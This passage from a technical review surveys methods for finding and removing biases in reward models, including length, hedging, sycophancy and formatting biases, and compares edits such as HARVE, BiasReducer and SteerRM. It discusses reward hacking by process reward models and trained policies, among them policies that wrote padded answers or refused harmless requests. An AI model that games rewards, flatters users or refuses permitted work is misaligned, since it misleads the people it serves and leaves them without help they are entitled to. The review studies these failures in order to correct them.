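| 0 | Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| 1 | Repeated words | −0.76 | 0% |
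| 2 | Extra spaces between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| 3 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

An auditor would be unlikely to think of checking for triple spaces. The search also found that, when users asked about made-up events, the reward model favoured answers with an invented quotation from an official. The researchers then tested a broader attribute, plausible false details about the event. Adding such details raised the reward by 2.5 points, but the judge preferred those answers only 16% of the time.

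The search produced 17 candidates from 7 of 20 topics, and 10 held up on new prompts. To find out what the search might miss, Wang and colleagues added artificial preferences to a reward model's scores. The first step often suggested the right attribute even when the added preference was weak compared with random noise, but it worked best when only some of the sampled answers had the attribute. Repeatedly varying the candidates can partly make up for a lack of such variety in the samples, since the search reached triple spaces from a single typo.

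The results also depend on which prompts are used. Skywork-V2-8B strongly preferred lists in answers to how-to questions but showed no such preference across a broad mix of prompts, so an audit that averaged over all prompts would have missed it.

In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) use the reward model's own scores, rather than named attributes, to steer a language model toward good answers that score badly and bad answers that score well. They report that editing along named attributes found bad answers with high scores but failed to find good answers with low ones. Their method produces individual failures that can serve as training data, but someone still has to work out what the failures have in common.

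### Faults and tastes

Hardly anyone would defend triple spaces or invented quotations, but people disagree about length, so it is harder to judge. Bharadwaj and colleagues measured agreement among their annotators by counting a unanimous vote as 100% and a two-to-one split as 67%. Three people choosing at random between two answers would average 75%. The annotators averaged 71.9% for length and 74.1% for flattery. The majority vote on any one of these pairs is therefore weak evidence about which answer is better, and a reward model's disagreement with that vote is weak evidence that the model is wrong. The overall rates are more informative, since the majority chose the longer answer only about a third of the time.

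Agreement was highest for vagueness, at 85.7%, but the researchers did that annotation themselves because the questions required technical knowledge. They presumably knew what the study was testing.

Using a language model as the judge avoids the need for human votes, but the judge may share the reward model's biases. Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges. These models preferred the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Wang and colleagues don't count a preference as a bias if the judge shares it, so their search can't find it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is newer and may flatter less, but their paper doesn't compare its judgements with those of a human panel.

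Wang and colleagues also removed candidate biases that they did not themselves consider undesirable. One of the 17 that remained is a supposed preference for answers that, when a user wants a conspiracy theory confirmed, suggest talking to a mental health professional if the topic is causing distress. Some people would find that suggestion patronising, but others would want the reward model to favour it.

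## Removing length, hedging and position from five reward models

A reward model can lose a bias without any retraining if one direction in its activations carries that bias and little else. Fein and colleagues tested this on five reward models. For each suspected bias, they built a direction from pairs of answers that differed in the relevant feature. They then projected it out just before the reward head, the final component that turns activations into a score. If the head is linear, with weights w, this has the same effect as changing the head itself:

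w · (h − (p · h) p) = (w − (w · p) p) · h

Removing a direction p therefore changes the scores only if w has a component along p.

Four of the five models were recent and strong. Skywork-Llama-8B, Skywork-Qwen-8B and the much smaller Skywork-Qwen-0.6B belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, and AllenAI-Llama-8B comes from the Allen Institute for AI. The fifth is an older model that the OpenAssistant project built on DeBERTa, a small language model.

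### Length

To test for length bias, the researchers had a language model solve school maths problems many times and kept one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. The same language model then expanded the correct solutions to an average of 477 words. A reward model that ignored length would prefer the correct solution equally often whether it was short or long. The length direction is the average difference between the long and short correct solutions. The table shows how often each reward model preferred the correct solution before and after removing the length direction.

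| Reward model | Short correct solution | Long correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5%, 45.8% | 83.7%, 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3%, 78.9% | 67.5%, 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9%, 84.5% | 71.0%, 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2%, 81.9% | 56.2%, 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2%, 75.3% | 67.7%, 69.8% |

DeBERTa's 83.7% accuracy came from length alone. The model could not tell correct solutions from incorrect ones of similar length, and with the length direction removed, it did no better than guessing on either version.

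The newer models instead penalized long answers. Expanding a correct solution made them 7.5 to 25 percentage points less likely to prefer it to a wrong one. Their developers had curated the training data to avoid a preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can overcorrect. Part of the drop may be justified, since the language model could have introduced mistakes while expanding the solutions. The edit reduced the drops to between 3 and 6.4 points, although the change for Skywork-Llama-8B was not statistically significant.

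The researchers then applied the same direction to RewardBench 2. DeBERTa's correlation between length and reward fell from 0.61 to 0.07. In the other four models the correlation rose slightly, with the largest increase in AllenAI-Llama-8B, from 0.37 to 0.44. Removing a penalty on length should raise the correlation, but an auditor who looked only at that number would conclude that the edit had made the bias worse. The auditor can't tell from the correlation which explanation is right, because the longer answers in RewardBench 2 may also be better.

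### Hedging and stated confidence

For hedging, the researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before an answer. They argue that a reward model able to do the task should rank the four possible answers like this:

r(correct) ≥ r(correct, hedged) ≥ r(wrong, hedged) ≥ r(wrong)

The models' scores mostly violated the last of these inequalities, and the models often scored a plain wrong answer above a hedged correct one. Hedging the correct answer lowered accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average, with drops ranging from 9.4 points for DeBERTa to 30.6 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B. On maths problems, Skywork-Llama-8B scored a hedged wrong answer above the same answer without hedging only 0.7% of the time. After the edit, hedging a correct answer changed average accuracy by less than 4 points in every model.

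The edit also made the preference for plain answers depend on whether the model had judged the question correctly. Before the edit, on MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge, Skywork-Llama-8B preferred the plain correct answer to the hedged one for 99.7% of the questions it had judged correctly and 98.6% of those it had misjudged. After the edit, the figures were 65.4% and 33.7%. The general penalty for hedging had presumably hidden this difference.

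The direction also worked on ordinary answers. The edit changed which of two answers the reward model preferred in 257 cases on RewardBench 2. On average, GPT-5.1 rated the uncertainty of the newly preferred answers at 3.3 out of 10 and the previously preferred ones at 2.4. These ratings don't show whether the extra uncertainty was justified.

Bias from explicit statements of confidence was harder to correct. The researchers added a label of low, medium or high confidence to correct answers and recorded which label earned the highest reward. They measured calibration as the correlation between that label and whether the model had judged the question correctly. The repair scales the amount it subtracts by a strength α, where 1 removes the confidence directions completely.

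| Reward model | No edit | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 | −0.01 |
| DeBERTa | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The full edit doubled calibration in Skywork-Qwen-8B but cut it by more than half in the two models based on Llama, which had started with the best calibration. Fein and colleagues suggest that in such models the directions also carry the model's real confidence, so removing them discards useful information. At α = 1.5 the edit reverses the directions instead of removing them, and calibration falls to almost zero in the four newer models. Choosing the right strength therefore requires testing each reward model on questions with known answers.

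### The order of the options

The order of the options in multiple-choice questions affected all five models. The researchers moved the correct answer through positions A to D and measured how much accuracy varied. For DeBERTa on maths problems, the standard deviation across the four positions was 27.7 points, and the edit reduced it to 4.3. The newer models varied less, and the edit helped them less. The standard deviation fell from 10.8 to 7.9 for AllenAI-Llama-8B and from 7.8 to 6.4 for Skywork-Qwen-8B, and it stayed at about 7.6 for Skywork-Llama-8B.

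The researchers also listed the options in a sentence instead of labelling them. DeBERTa did better when the correct answer came last, and the others generally did better when it came first. The edit reduced the gap in Skywork-Llama-8B's accuracy on maths problems between the two orders from 24.3 points to 19.1.

These improvements were small even though removing one direction made position almost undetectable to a linear classifier. A classifier trained on Skywork-Qwen-8B's activations could identify the correct answer's position with an AUC of up to 0.94. After the researchers removed the direction it used, a new classifier reached only 0.52. The order of the options probably affects which answer the model judges correct in layers before the last one, so removing position information from the last layer would not undo that judgement. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward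 Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, found that neurons in early layers carry most of the bias signals they studied, which fits this explanation.

### Effects on overall accuracy

The repairs had little effect on ordinary ranking. Mean accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3% after the length edit. The researchers' statistical test showed only that the loss was smaller than five points, about the spread among the top five models on the leaderboard. AllenAI-Llama-8B lost 1.9 points. DeBERTa had little accuracy to lose because it had scored 26.4%, close to guessing on a test that mostly offers four answers per prompt.

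Accuracy also doesn't reflect changes in the size of the rewards. In one Skywork model, removing the hedging direction reduced the average gap in reward between better and worse answers from 20.2 points to 5.2. This hardly affects a ranking, but many training methods balance the reward against a penalty for moving away from the original policy, and smaller differences in reward would give that penalty more influence.

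A more practical test is whether a reward model picks better answers after the edit. A small Llama model wrote 64 solutions to each of 807 new maths problems, and each reward model chose one solution per problem. The table shows the correlation between reward and length among solutions to the same problem, and the share of chosen solutions that were correct, before and after the length edit.

| Reward model | Correlation with length | Correct choices |
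|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.297, −0.005 | 32.8%, 36.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.030, 0.001 | 71.5%, 71.3% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.022, −0.007 | 68.3%, 68.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | −0.005, −0.008 | 71.9%, 71.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | −0.024, −0.013 | 65.8%, 65.7% |

Average accuracy rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%, and the whole gain came from DeBERTa. The newer models had almost no correlation to remove in this test. They had penalized length when one solution was more than twice as long as the other, and the sampled solutions may have differed less in length.

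The researchers repeated the test with open-ended requests from AlpacaEval. They built a new direction from the two longest and two shortest of 64 answers to each prompt. Unlike the maths pairs, these answers could also differ in quality, so the direction could mix length with quality. After an adjustment for length, a judge preferred the edited model's choices to the original's in 51.5% to 54.4% of comparisons for four reward models. The figure for AllenAI-Llama-8B was 46.2%, so the edit made its choices worse.

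The AlpacaEval test also shows why an audit should compare answers to the same prompt. An earlier method, which estimates the overall relationship between length and reward and subtracts it from the scores, reduced their average correlation across all prompts from 0.32 to 0.04. Among answers to the same prompt, however, it raised the average size of the correlation from 0.10 to 0.12, while the edit by Fein and colleagues lowered it to 0.04. The correlation within each prompt is the one that matters for best-of-N, which compares only answers to the same prompt.

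### Agreement with users and model styles

Reward models also favour answers that agree with the user. Fein and colleagues added a sentence such as "I think the answer is X" to questions that a reward model had judged correctly. When X was wrong, the models preferred it to the correct answer between 24% (Skywork-Qwen-8B) and 63% (DeBERTa) of the time.

They then built a direction from answers that agreed or disagreed with the user and projected it out. The table shows their results before and after the edit, averaged over four test sets. The middle column covers questions that the model would otherwise have judged correctly, and the last column covers those it would have got wrong.

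| Reward model | Accepts a wrong suggestion | Accepts a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 67%, 64% | 44%, 29% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 46%, 35% | 47%, 26% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 26%, 18% | 44%, 26% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 52%, 50% | 82%, 28% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 29%, 24% | 39%, 27% |

In every model, the edit reduced agreement with correct hints more than agreement with wrong ones. AllenAI-Llama-8B fared worst, becoming much worse at using a correct hint and hardly better at resisting a wrong one. A user's opinion is evidence about the answer, and the edit removes its influence whether or not the user is right.

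Fein and colleagues conclude that some biases, such as length, are simple enough for a linear repair, while agreement is not. As further evidence, they report that a linear classifier separated agreement with a correct user from agreement with a mistaken one with an AUC of only 0.49 to 0.77, compared with 0.84 to 1.00 for separating long from short solutions. But the agreement test measures whether a model represents good and bad agreement differently, while the length test measures only whether it represents length. A closer equivalent for length would be to separate useful detail from padding, which might be just as hard.

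They also count sensitivity to model styles among the biases that are hard to repair linearly. To measure it, they calculated the probability of each of 4,800 answers under ten language models. They treated an answer as resembling a model's style if that model assigned it a higher probability than the other nine did. All five reward models gave higher scores to answers that resembled the style of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.37. The average size of the correlation across the ten styles was only about 0.1.

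This doesn't establish a bias, because answers that resemble Qwen2.5's may be better. The case for calling it resistant is also weak. Removing one style direction lowered a linear classifier's AUC from 0.66–0.85 to 0.53–0.62, which is no worse than the result for length. The researchers don't report testing whether a similar edit changes the rewards.

### Editing the reward head with HARVE

Other methods intervene in different parts of the network. *SteerRM* (2026), for example, zeroes SAE features for formatting inside the reward model, while two others edit only the weights of the reward head. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) introduced the first of these two, along with RewardHackBench, a set of 1,203 pairs of answers, one good and one with a hidden flaw. Most pairs concern law and compliance. Two lawyers wrote or revised the good answers, and GPT-5-mini introduced flaws, such as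 invented court cases or missing caveats, while keeping the length about the same.

For each reward model, HARVE starts with the three or four kinds of flaw that the model handles worst. It uses only the training pairs in which the model gave the flawed answer a higher score. For each kind of flaw k, the direction is

vₖ = sum of (h_flawed − h_good) over these pairs, scaled to length 1

The edit then reduces or reverses the part of the reward head that lies along these directions:

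w′ = w − αPw

Here P projects onto the space that the directions span, so the edited head's response to each direction is

w′ · vₖ = (1 − α) w · vₖ

The product w · vₖ is always positive, because the model scored the flawed answer higher in every pair used. At α = 1, the flawed and good answers in those pairs get equal scores on average. The researchers chose values of α from 1.10 to 2.50, so the edited models penalise the directions they previously rewarded. This largely guarantees success on the training pairs, so the edit has to be judged on new pairs.

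On new pairs with the targeted flaws, average accuracy across eight reward models rose from 62% to 86%, compared with 70% for the better of two fine-tuning methods. This is impressive because each direction came from only about nine pairs on average, and sometimes only three. On other kinds of flaw, accuracy rose in five models and fell by up to 1.9 points in three. These averages come from the paper's results table, but its text gives a smaller average gain on the targeted flaws, 21.1 points.

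Accuracy on RM-Bench Hard rose by an average of 5.3 points in the same table. Nearly half of this gain came from RM-Mistral-7B, which went from 44.4% to 65.1% with an α of 2.5. At that setting, the edited head responded to the removed directions 1.5 times as strongly as before, with the opposite sign. Reversing a bias can raise the Hard score while lowering the Easy one, as the worked example with length showed, and the paper reports only the Hard split. Liu and colleagues also considered RM-Bench results when they chose α, so the gain is not fully independent evidence.

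### Choosing the edits with BiasReducer

*BiasReducer* covers seven attributes: length, needless verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and sycophancy (flattering or deferring to the user). It trains an SAE-like encoder on the differences between preferred and rejected answers, but ties one entry zₐ to each attribute a. The length entry, for example, must track differences in word count and respond correctly when a rewrite makes an answer longer or shorter.

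The method then finds the direction in activation space that varies with the attribute and edits the reward head along it:

Cₐ = covariance of h and zₐ

w′ = w − λ × (w · Cₐ) / (Cₐ · Cₐ) × Cₐ

At λ = 1, the score no longer correlates with zₐ on the training data. The researchers chose the λ that changed the scores most without lowering accuracy on separate preference pairs by more than two points. This limit guards against damage, which could not be detected from Hard accuracy or a lower correlation.

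For each new dataset, the method selects the attributes that appear to influence the scores most and applies up to four edits. It uses the test answers but not the labels showing which ones are better. The table gives average accuracy for five reward models.

| Test | Original | Best fine-tuning method | One edit | Up to four edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench Hard | 52.5% | 56.7% | 58.7% | 60.8% |
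| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8% | 37.6% | 48.5% | 50.8% |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 71.6% | 73.0% | 73.9% |

BiasReducer's gain of 8.3 points on RM-Bench Hard is larger than HARVE's average gain, but the two papers mostly used different reward models. On RM-Mistral-7B, which both tested, BiasReducer raised the score by 10.7 points and HARVE by 20.7.

Scores on Arena-StyleConflict don't show whether a bias was removed or reversed. The test contains only pairs where people preferred the shorter answer, so a reward model that always chose the shorter one would score 100%. For one reward model, BiasReducer ran this test with a length edit at λ = 1.5, a setting that turns a positive correlation with length into a negative one. The paper does not report results on RM-Bench's Easy split.

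The choice of direction mattered more than the strength of the edit. A single edit along the decoder's direction for the attribute improved the three tests by only 0.4 to 0.6 points, while the same edit along Cₐ improved them by 6.0 to 15.7 points. Cₐ includes anything that varies with the attribute in ordinary answers, so the length edit may also affect formatting or level of detail. That breadth may be why the edit works better on tests that combine several biases, but it also makes the edit less specific. The two-point limit on lost accuracy is the main protection against removing something useful.

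### Training policies on the edited reward

HARVE's evaluation covers only the reward models, but *BiasReducer* also tests policies trained on the edited rewards. The researchers trained two small chat models with GRPO, a method that generates several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They trained each model once with the original RM-Mistral-7B and once with the edited version, keeping everything else the same. Claude Sonnet 5 then judged their answers to 100 new prompts.

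| Policy and reward | Quality, out of 10 | Needlessly verbose | Sycophantic | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 4.24 | 53% | 6% | 274 |
| Qwen3-4B, original reward | 4.29 | 74% | 8% | 331 |
| Qwen3-4B, edited reward | 4.53 | 58% | 4% | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, before training | 3.85 | 66% | 6% | 301 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, original reward | 4.02 | 70% | 11% | 318 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, edited reward | 4.01 | 55% | 3% | 291 |

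The original reward made both policies wordier, and the edit prevented most or all of this without lowering quality. The difference in verbosity, about 15 answers in 100, is reasonably convincing. The differences in sycophancy are only four and eight answers, and the paper gives no margin of error for the quality scores. The experiment used RM-Mistral-7B, which BiasReducer had improved most on two of the three earlier tests, so other reward models might benefit less.

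When the reward models instead chose the best of 256 answers, the edit reduced needless verbosity from 65% to 59% for Qwen3-4B and from 74% to 62% for Llama-3.2-3B. The chosen answers were about equally good, with quality rising by 0.01 and 0.06 points.

Claude Sonnet 5 also checked for unsupported confidence, but the paper doesn't report this measure for the trained policies. That result would have been useful because removing one bias can strengthen another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein et al., 2026) found that penalising length during training produced shorter answers but made the policy overconfident.

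## Sparse features inside reward models

A projection like the one Fein and colleagues used can remove information about quality along with information about length or hedging. SAE features are meant to be narrower, so an auditor might be able to remove information about formatting and keep the rest.

### Early work

The earliest attempt studied trained policies, not reward models. In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (2023), Luke Marks, Abdullah and colleagues rewarded three tiny language models for using positive words when continuing film reviews. (Luke Marks is not the Samuel Marks who led the auditing game.) The reward came from a list of words rated by people, so the researchers knew exactly what they were teaching. They trained SAEs on the layers that had changed most, then used GPT-4 to describe the features and pick out those related to the task. Zeroing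 these features lowered the average reward from 2.07 to 1.96 in one model and from 1.95 to 1.69 in another, and left it unchanged at 1.43 in the third. The paper does not compare this with zeroing random features.

A preliminary report by Marks, Abdullah and colleagues shows how the labels can mislead. In one trained model, 21 of the 50 features they examined had labels about opinions or reviews of films, compared with 13 in the same model before training. The researchers doubted that an untrained model would have that many. Because all their sample texts were film reviews, a feature for negative opinions in general would have looked like one for negative film reviews.

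In *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, Riggs Smith and Brinkmann (2024) studied an actual reward model with 7 billion parameters. They looked for the SAE features that most raised or lowered the reward, and checked these effects by intervening on the features. They also wrote an answer by hand to exploit the features they had found. They found, for instance, that web addresses lowered the reward. A reader commenting on the post called such features superficial, since a language model can know many useful addresses. Another comment suggested using SAEs to check counterfactual pairs. For example, an auditor who shortens an answer may accidentally delete its final full stop, and the SAE would show that a second feature had changed.

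### Finding and zeroing formatting features

*SteerRM* uses counterfactual pairs to choose the features, so the choice doesn't depend on labels. GPT-4.1 mini wrote 500 answers in Markdown and a copy of each with only the markup removed. For each SAE feature j, the researchers computed d, its average activation on the Markdown version minus its average activation on the plain one. They then ranked the features by

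score of j = (mean of d over the pairs) / (variance of d over the pairs + a small constant)

after rescaling the mean and the variance to run from 0 to 1. A feature scores highly if Markdown raises its activation by a similar amount in every pair. The researchers kept the top ten. Whenever the reward model scores an answer, the SAE encodes the activations, sets those ten features to zero and passes the decoded result to the next layer. The reward model's weights stay the same.

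The researchers used existing SAEs built for Llama-3.1-8B, the language model from which six of the reward models were made. These SAEs reconstructed the reward models' activations well up to layer 9 and much worse after that, so the researchers searched only layers 0 to 9. Most of the 100 top-ranked features were in layers 1 to 3. This fits Shinoda and colleagues' finding that early layers carry most bias signals, but the search could not have found formatting features in the other two thirds of the network.

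The automatic labels for these features were poor. One feature responded to the double asterisks that mark bold text, but its label referred to "sections highlighting key features or attributes". Another responded to headings and code blocks, but its label referred to software installation. An auditor who searched the labels for "formatting" could have missed both.

The table shows accuracy on RM-Bench before and after the edit. The last model is based on Gemma 2 and has its own SAEs.

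| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 88.9%, 83.9% | 74.9%, 74.1% | 47.3%, 56.5% |
| QRM | 87.8%, 81.1% | 73.4%, 71.2% | 47.5%, 54.9% |
| URM | 83.9%, 78.3% | 73.7%, 73.0% | 53.7%, 61.0% |
| AllenAI, from the base Llama | 85.5%, 81.3% | 73.3%, 71.8% | 51.0%, 54.4% |
| AllenAI, from the chat version | 90.7%, 87.1% | 75.8%, 75.1% | 43.8%, 50.1% |
| Tulu 3 | 91.9%, 86.4% | 73.8%, 73.6% | 33.9%, 44.2% |
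| GRM (Gemma) | 87.6%, 83.3% | 68.2%, 68.1% | 39.1%, 44.8% |

Across the six Llama models, accuracy rose by an average of 7.3 points on Hard, fell by 5.1 on Easy and fell by 1.0 on Normal. Overall accuracy rose by only about half a point. A drop on Easy is expected, because formatting had been helping the models there and a real repair should remove that help. Normal is a better test for damage because both answers have the same style, and accuracy there barely changed. HARVE and BiasReducer reported only the Hard split, so these results are the clearest evidence so far that an edit reduced a style bias without reversing it.

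The repair shrank the average gap between Easy and Hard by only about 30%. Some of the remaining gap may come from a preference for length, since the answers in RM-Bench differ in length as well as formatting.

The result also depends on the sample of pairs. With 100 pairs instead of 500, six of the ten features were the same, but the Skywork model's gain on Hard fell from 9.2 points to 1.4. With 1,000 pairs, nine features were the same and the gain was 6.8 points.

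The researchers tried the same procedure on politeness. They took 200 pairs of maths and code answers and added phrases such as "glad to help" to the wrong ones. This lowered the Skywork model's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%, and zeroing politeness features raised it to 66.0%. The drop amounts to nine pairs and the rise to ten, and the paper doesn't report how the edited model did on the original answers.

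The experiment also lacks an important control. The edit replaces the activations with the SAE's reconstruction, which is imperfect even when no feature is zeroed. In the layers used, reconstruction alone changed the reward by about 0.65 to 1.14 points. Running RM-Bench with reconstruction alone, and with ten random features zeroed, would show how much of the gain comes from zeroing the formatting features.

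### Whether the autoencoder was needed

To find out whether a simpler edit would do, the *SteerRM* researchers computed d, the average difference between the activations for the Markdown and plain versions, and subtracted it at each layer they edited:

h′ = h − d

Overall accuracy fell to between 47.6% and 59.5%, where guessing would give 50%. The Skywork model's accuracy dropped from 88.9% to 20.8% on Easy and rose from 47.3% to 81.5% on Hard, so it now usually scored the plainer answer higher. The paper concludes that this kind of repair requires sparse features.

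The comparison doesn't show that formatting and quality are entangled. Subtracting d shifts the plain answers as much as the formatted ones, so the difference between them remains. If the rest of the network were linear, the shift would change every score equally and leave the rankings the same. The collapse shows only that a large constant shift disrupts the model. A fair test would project the direction out. Fein and colleagues did this for length with little loss of accuracy, although they edited only the last layer.

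Editing sparse features can also harm a reward model, and an auditor who checks only Hard accuracy could choose the more harmful edit. All the Llama reward models share one set of SAEs, so the researchers could apply the ten features found on Skywork to the other five models. On Tulu 3, this raised Hard accuracy by 28.4 points, nearly three times the gain from the model's own ten features. But Easy accuracy fell from 91.9% to 54.2%, and Normal accuracy from 73.8% to 63.4%.

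Paired texts can also reveal features that respond to wording in general. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) studies reward models that reverse a preference when someone rephrases an answer without changing its meaning. It uses SAEs to isolate features that predict preferences but are easily disturbed by rephrasing.

### Building the score from features

In *SteerRM*, most of the network lies between the edited features and the score. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, propose a design called SARM that removes this distance. They discard the upper half of a Llama model, attach an SAE encoder to the middle layer and compute the reward from the features active at the answer's last token:

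r = Σ wᵢzᵢ

Here zᵢ is the activation of feature i and wᵢ is its learned weight. The SAE is trained first, on the last token of each sentence in ordinary text. It is then frozen while the weights and the layers below it are trained on preference pairs.

Using an SAE encoder doesn't seem to make the reward model worse. A version with 4.3 billion parameters scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for a conventional Skywork model with 7.5 billion. Replacing the SAE encoder with a random one of the same size lowered the score to 68.4.

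GPT-4o labelled the features by reading texts from RM-Bench that activated them. The table gives four examples.

| Label | Weight, in ten-thousandths | A text that activates it |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations and programming | +8.0 | A sentence giving the final answer in a box |
| Ethical considerations | +7.1 | An invitation to ask further questions |
| Derogatory and offensive | −8.3 | A warning that the reader might die |
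| Harmful actions and advice | −8.8 | Advice to delete the evidence of a hack |

The weights have the signs one would hope for, but the texts fit the positive labels less well. The "ethical" feature activates on a polite closing line as well as on advice about privacy, so it could reward pleasantries. Two of the three texts shown for the "calculations" feature end with a boxed answer, so that feature could reward solutions that look finished, whether or not the calculation is right.

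In SARM, changing wᵢ changes the reward by zᵢ times that change, so no experiment is needed to show that every active feature with a nonzero weight affects the score. Checking whether a feature's label is correct does require a test, and the paper reports one for only a single feature. The researchers chose the feature most associated with safe answers, using a selection score from *SAFER* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025), which uses SAE features to select preference data. When they multiplied the feature's weight by a constant, the rewards for good answers to safety prompts rose while other rewards hardly changed.

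Given the formula, this shows only that the feature is active mostly on good answers to safety prompts. A feature that detects a refusal phrase could show the same pattern. Testing the label would require rewriting answers so that they stay safe but lose the stock phrases, or keep the phrases but become unsafe, and checking whether the feature's activation changes with the safety or with the phrases. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that SAE features aren't guaranteed to match human concepts.

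*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) also builds a reward model on SAE features, mainly to save computation. It selects the 128 features whose activity is most typical of preferred answers and the 128 most typical of rejected ones. A small network then computes a score from the activations' projections onto those 256 features' directions. The method needs less than 1% of the trainable parameters of ordinary reward models, and it was the most accurate of the methods compared on a test of truthfulness. But it selects features only by their frequency in the training pairs, so it would select a proxy that is common among preferred answers as easily as a sign of quality.

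### Correcting for reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing what the reward is supposed to measure. *Causal Reward Adjustment* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2025) studies it in process reward models, which score each step of a solution. A search procedure keeps the partial solutions with the highest scores and extends them. The researchers found a faulty step with a high score in about half of the wrong solutions. One such step, which scored 0.973, required a number to be both at least 5 and at most −5.

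They trained SAEs on two process reward models and labelled the faulty but high-scoring steps as hacked and all others as normal. A feature counted as a suspect if its average activation differed between the groups by more than four standard errors. They then adjusted the reward R for a step x by averaging over the suspect feature's usual values z:

adjusted reward = Σ P(z) × R(x with the feature set to z)

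Suppose a feature is on in half of all steps, and a step would score 0.9 with it on and 0.5 with it off. The adjusted score is 0.7 whether or not the step has the feature, so the feature no longer raises the score.

With three different policies, the adjustment raised average accuracy from 57.3% to 60.2% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 77.9% to 79.5% on GSM8K, a set of school problems. It lowered the scores of hacked steps by about 0.04 on average and hardly changed those of normal steps. Adjusting random features had almost no effect, so the choice of features mattered.

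This control doesn't show that the features are spurious. Every hacked step was wrong, while many normal steps were right, so the test could have picked features that indicate errors or difficult topics. The paper reports how strongly the chosen features were active but not what they responded to. The method may be useful for repairing a reward model, but it doesn't identify the proxy, which an audit would need to do.

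In one layer, the SAE had about 3,600 features active at a time, nearly as many as the 4,096 numbers in the activations, so its features may be no easier to interpret than raw activations. The labels may also contain errors. The paper describes one hacked solution as missing a minus sign, but the printed solution has the sign and reaches the correct answer, −256.

### Reconstructing a reward from the policy

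An outside auditor may have a trained policy but not the reward model behind it. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, try to recover the reward from the policy's behaviour. Their starting point is a standard result about training against a reward R with a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the original policy. In the ideal case, the trained policy gives answer y the probability

P_trained(y) = P_original(y) × exp(R(y)/β) / Z

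where Z depends only on the prompt. Answers that became more likely during training must therefore have had higher rewards. To estimate R, the researchers show a network one answer from the trained policy and four from the original, and train it to pick out the trained policy's answer:

P(answer i is the trained policy's) = exp(Rᵢ) / Σ exp(Rⱼ)

The method was tested on policies trained with five known reward models. The reconstructed and actual rewards had rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89. New policies trained on the reconstructed rewards won 46% to 49% of comparisons with the original policies, so they were almost as good.

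An SAE then splits the reconstructed reward into a weighted sum of features, as in SARM. To find the features behind a known fault, the researchers collect examples of it and compare each feature's contribution to the reward there with its usual contribution:

Hᵢ = (average contribution on faulty answers − usual average) / usual standard deviation

A feature counts as a hacking feature if it raises the reward on the faulty answers and H exceeds 2. For a policy that wrote overlong answers, this test gave 22 features, with labels about elaboration, restatement, caveats and padded lists. For an overcautious policy, it gave 19, with labels about refusals, hedging and safety phrases. The total contribution of the length features identified faulty answers with an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.79 for a simple rule based on length.

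Beigi and colleagues used the features to retrain the policies in four ways. The refusal figures come from an experiment on caution, and the win rates come from a separate experiment on length.

| Training | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused | Win rate at equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 23.4% | 89.8% | 50.0% |
| Original reward with a length penalty | 16.8% | 89.0% | 56.2% |
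| Hacking features dropped from the reward | 10.8% | 90.8% | 63.5% |
| Hacking features penalised | 8.2% | 91.2% | 67.2% |
| Hacking features capped | 8.8% | 90.9% | 68.5% |
| Fine-tuning on answers with little hacking | 11.5% | 90.2% | 71.8% |

Every repair reduced false refusals by at least half, and none reduced correct ones. The edits to chat models' refusal directions did worse, removing many correct refusals along with the false ones. The paper doesn't report a control in which the policy receives the same extra training with random features removed, so the share of the improvement due to these particular features is unknown.

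The researchers say the method finds these patterns without being told what to look for, but it needs 100 to 500 examples of the fault. They acknowledge that this limits its use on unexpected faults. The examples may also have shaped the labels, because GPT-4o described each feature from the passages in the faulty answers that activated it most. Almost any feature found in overlong answers might therefore have been labelled as being about verbosity. Luke Marks and colleagues had the same problem with film reviews.

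### Good reasoning or a finished solution

*Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (Nagilla, Manta et al., August 2026) shows how easily a set of features can be misinterpreted. Nagilla, Manta and colleagues wanted to find features for good reasoning, so they trained an SAE on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, a language model rather than a reward model, as it processed 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward solutions.

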